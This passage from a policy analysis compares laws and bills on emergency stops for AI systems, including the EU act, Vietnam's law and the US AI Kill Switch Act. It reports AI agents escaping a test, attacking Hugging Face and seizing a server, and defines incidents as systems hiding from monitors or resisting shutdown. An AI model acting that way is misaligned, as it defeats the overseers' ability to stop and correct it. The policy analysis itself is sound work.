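No public authority may operate an AI system's emergency stop itself. National authorities can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a risky system, and a recall can include disabling it. The company may have up to fifteen working days to comply. In those three weeks the refund agent would pay out about $30 million, so a recall can't replace a stop that the operator controls. The European Commission can also require the maker of a general-purpose model to restrict or withdraw it. A maker that refuses risks a fine of up to 3%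 of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The EU duty can also pass to a company that is less able to carry it out. A company that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or sells it under its own name, takes over the original supplier's duties. The original supplier may still be running the model, but the act then requires it mainly to help the new supplier show that the system complies.

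Korea has the opposite gap, because officials can ask companies to use a shutdown function that the law doesn't require them to build. The science minister may only recommend that companies adopt an "emergency shutdown". The head of any central agency can ask a company to activate one to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the company must comply unless it has good cause not to. A company without a shutdown function could presumably cite that as good cause.

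Perez considers Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, the most complete national law in assigning responsibility. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authority, which can also require a suspension. Older systems have 12 to 18 months to comply. During that time, the authority can suspend one if it finds a risk of serious harm, even before an incident.

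None of these stopping provisions makes anyone responsible for testing a stop by using it. The EU supplier has to assess its oversight measures in technical documents before the system goes on sale, but this assessment is done on paper, so a stop that has never worked could pass it.

### What the laws leave out

Perez found that none of the seven fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to keep or when the system may run again.

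Different companies may control an agent's model, tools, servers and power supply, so stopping it may require them to coordinate. No law in force covers the servers, chips or electricity, or provides for a halt in several places at once. If only one company is ordered to stop the agent, refunds it has already queued could therefore still go out. The EU act sets the sequence in which companies must inform one another and the authorities, but it doesn't require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped.

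Without such duties, a joint stop depends on voluntary cooperation. Antivirus companies, internet registries and service providers worked together to contain the Conficker computer worm, which began to spread in 2008. A participant later said that the group couldn't force anyone to do anything, because they would have left.

Of these laws, only China's 2026 rules partly address preserving evidence, by requiring a provider that stops its service over a major security threat to store the relevant records. None of the laws specifies who may authorise a restart or on what grounds, whereas the US aviation regulator specified both for the Boeing 737 MAX.

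Perez proposes that before an agent goes live, every company needed to stop it should agree to a binding plan. In an emergency, a public agency could order hosting companies and other infrastructure providers to interrupt a named activity. Each order would include reasons and conditions for a restart, and would expire after a short period unless the agency showed a fresh need. The plan would help most when several companies have to act within minutes. However, someone must first identify the activity, which OpenAI did not do until July 20 in the Hugging Face case.

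Thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots that address the same problem, and counting them as one would change the result from seven in 40 to seven in 28. The survey also leaves out rules for older activities that now use AI, such as driving, and some of the strictest rules on stopping are in those fields. The general finding still holds with both limitations.

### Is default-off operation ever compulsory?

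The stopping provisions in the seven laws don't require an agent to start in rehearsal or to wait for several enabling switches. The closest binding rule covered here is an EU rule that bars autonomous mobile machinery from operating while its supervisory function is inactive. That rule may apply to a warehouse robot, but it doesn't apply to a refund agent.

In financial regulation, the US market access rule is closer to an external gate. The rule, which the SEC enforced against Knight Capital, concerns the controls that orders must pass before they reach the market. Those controls can block a faulty order, but they don't require the trading program to start in rehearsal mode.

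China's 2023 rules provide for a security assessment and a filing with the authorities, which work somewhat like a switch that turns a service on. But the assessment covers the service as a whole, and an agent that is safe to launch may still need a check before each payment.

An American bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would come closer to requiring default-off configuration. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) reports that the bill would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop standards for tracking agents, verifying who built them and letting people grant and revoke their access. An agent that has no access until someone grants it is default-off. Companies might not have to follow the standards; most of the institute's existing guidance on AI is voluntary.

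### American law without a general stop

The United States has no federal law on stopping AI. An executive order of June 2026 sets up voluntary government access to powerful models before release and states that it doesn't authorise compulsory licensing. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September, but it recommends audits and internal controls, not a means of halting a system. The government had to rely on export controls when it forced the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June.

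State laws mostly require reports. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, make developers report critical incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an authority within 24 hours. Neither law gives that authority the power to stop the model.

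California's legislature passed a broader rule, SB 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it that September. The bill would have required developers of the models it covered to be able "to promptly enact a full shutdown" of the training run, the model and every derivative they controlled. Developers would have had to describe in advance when they would order a shutdown and consider whether it might disrupt critical infrastructure. In some circumstances, operators of large computing clusters would also have needed the ability to carry out a full shutdown. The requirement wouldn't have applied to copies that other people had downloaded and ran themselves, because the developer doesn't control those.

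A narrower Californian bill, the PAUSE Act, which didn't become law, contained something very like a latching stop. If a companion chatbot's user expressed a credible crisis twice within 72 hours, the chatbot would have had to stop replying until a human moderator had reviewed the second message in context. The bill would have barred the operator from describing the pause to the user as a punishment, but the moderator could have been the operator's own employee. The pause might also have left a person in distress without a reply during the review, which could have been harmful if the moderator was slow.

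### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most detailed current proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917). Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, 2026. According to Perez, it is the first American proposal to give a public authority power over a running AI system.

The bill applies to systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing at US cloud prices. It covers companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The shop is far too small to be covered, but the company that runs the refund agent's model might be.

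Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, end users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. They would have 15 days to report any of these incidents:

- someone or something interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system hides a capability, intention or action from a monitor or shutdown mechanism;
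- the system does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of damage;
- people lose control of the system, which the bill defines as the system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

After consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of Homeland Security could determine that such an incident had occurred and order the company to take proportionate action, up to a full shutdown. Perez criticises the bill for responding to completed incidents instead of imminent harm. This is true of incidents defined by deaths or damage, but a system's hiding from its monitor could count as an incident before anyone is hurt. The definition of lost control may be too broad, because it sets no minimum harm and could cover a system that pursues a trivial unintended goal.

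The company would have to preserve the model and its operating records, notify users as far as practicable and confirm that it had carried out the order. The department would then verify this by audit, inspection or other means. This is the only one of the American proposals that requires companies to preserve such evidence when a system is stopped. But it sets no conditions for restarting, and the department would check only after an emergency order.

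Regular tests matter because of an exemption in the bill. A violation caused by a technical defect doesn't count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. As written, this seems to cover a shutdown control that fails during an emergency. A company that never tests its control could first discover the defect during an emergency and might still owe no penalty. The department might be able to require tests in its detailed rules, but the bill doesn't oblige it to.

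The penalties are up to $2 million a day for most violations and up to $20 million a day for breaching the emergency provisions. A company that just meets the revenue threshold earns about $1.4 million a day from the system, so either penalty could exceed what it gains by continuing the violation. For a company that earns $50 billion a year from its system, or $137 million a day, the higher penalty is at most about 15% of daily revenue. The largest developers, whose systems the most people use, would therefore have the weakest financial reason to obey. The department could also refer a case to the Attorney General, who could ask a court to intervene.

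### Would it have covered the Hugging Face attack?

Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, but the bill might not have applied to that attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) points out that an incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the attack began in a test.

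The government could argue that the test ended when the agents escaped, because the bill defines red-teaming (a deliberate search for a system's flaws) as testing in a controlled environment. It would also have to show that the bill covers the technology, which it does only if the company offers the technology to others. According to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), the attacking agent combined OpenAI's GPT with a model the company hadn't released. A court could reasonably decide either way.

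The exclusion is useful because developers need to provoke bad behaviour in tests, and they would do so less often if each success could lead to a shutdown order. But the incidents that Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed from Irregular's exercises also happened during tests, so the exclusion could leave out many of the clearest recent cases of agents harming outsiders. Lawmakers could still protect testing by excluding only incidents whose effects stay inside the test environment.

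### Where the federal bills stand

In late November the AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the new Congress begins in January. If it doesn't, he will have to reintroduce it, though he will then be in the leadership of a House with a Democratic majority. Giella reports that Trump said before the election that he would become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost Congress, so a majority may not be enough.

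In the Senate, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to give it a kill switch controlled by the company, not the government. On September 15, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that none of the Senate's AI bills had a timetable for a vote. The next day, Kennedy tried to pass his bill faster by asking for unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Rand Paul of Kentucky objected, so the Senate never voted on the bill's merits.

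The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Paul offered a bipartisan committee to study the risks instead. Kennedy refused because he expected another study to cause more delay. He had called his own bill imperfect but necessary, according to The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’*.

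Congress may also limit what states can require of AI developers. As introduced, another bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new requirements on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two authors, is reworking it to override only weaker state laws. That version would leave states more room to act first, as California tried to do with SB 1047.

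### What companies have promised

The leading developers' own policies mostly concern whether to build or release a model, not how to stop one that is already running. Perez finds that Anthropic's policy commits the company to delaying development and deployment as needed in two of three scenarios about its competitors. Google DeepMind's policy provides for withholding a model from release if the remaining risk is unacceptable. OpenAI promises to halt development of a model that reaches its "Critical" level of capability until the company has specified adequate safeguards.

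These promises can also be narrower than they sound. In August 2026, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that its Astra model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It paused internal work that didn't meet stronger security controls and moved the model to isolated test environments, but it continued development.

Microsoft's 2022 standard is more concrete about systems in use. It requires developers to describe how they would turn features off and how long the change would take to reach every system. That delay is useful to publish because it is part of the total time needed to stop a system. However, the standard assumes an off switch exists and doesn't require anyone to build one.

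A company may be able to stop its models even if its policy has a gap. OpenAI shut down the models involved in the Hugging Face attack, but finding the last version took nine days, and its policy set no deadline.

### The dispute over a compulsory stop

That delay is the best evidence for the supporters' main claim that a developer may not be able to stop its own system quickly. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, argues that no law guarantees that developers can. Supporters also deny that a stop would hold the industry back. In a statement published by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compares control systems to brakes, which he calls "the reason cars go fast".

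Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates considers the debate premature. He told NBC News that AI systems can't yet seize computers by themselves and resist shutdown, and that the discussion shows "how nontechnical various people are". His claim about seizing computers looks doubtful, because OpenAI's agents had taken over one of the company's internal servers by July 5. Gates would prefer compulsory monitoring, and he is right that a switch is of little use if nobody notices the fault. But someone still has to be able to act when monitoring detects one. If current systems are as easy to stop as he believes, their makers could easily meet the duty.

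Paul argued that a kill switch requirement could reach too far, because AI will be in so many products that doctors might have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. This is a fair criticism of a rule without clear limits, but it is much weaker against the House bill, whose thresholds exclude almost every company that merely uses AI. The department could, however, change those definitions every year.

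The doctor could still lose access to a model if its supplier had to shut it down. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the concern that businesses would lose a model they depend on. The House bill would require the department to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and the option of moving users to a backup or an earlier version. But only the company that receives an order could appeal to the department. A hospital that relies on the model would only get a notice, if practicable.

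As with licensed chips, officials could misuse a shutdown power against a company that had displeased them. Kennedy's bill avoids this by leaving the switch with the companies, but a company then decides whether to halt a product it earns money from, often using information that nobody outside can check.

The House bill gives officials this power and relies on review to restrain them. An order must be proportionate, the department must explain it to Congress, and the company can challenge it in a federal appeals court. But the order stays in force while the company appeals to the department, and a week can pass between the order and a decision. If the department doesn't respond, the appeal counts as refused. A company just above the revenue threshold would lose about $9.6 million in sales during that week. The order also has no expiry date, so the company has to seek its end.

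In June, Anthropic complained that the government had acted without a transparent process set out in law. The House bill would create a process, but only for incidents that fit its definitions. The government's stated concern about Fable 5 was that users could get past the model's safeguards, which doesn't obviously fit any of those definitions. The bill also leaves export controls unchanged, so officials could still use them and avoid the bill's safeguards.
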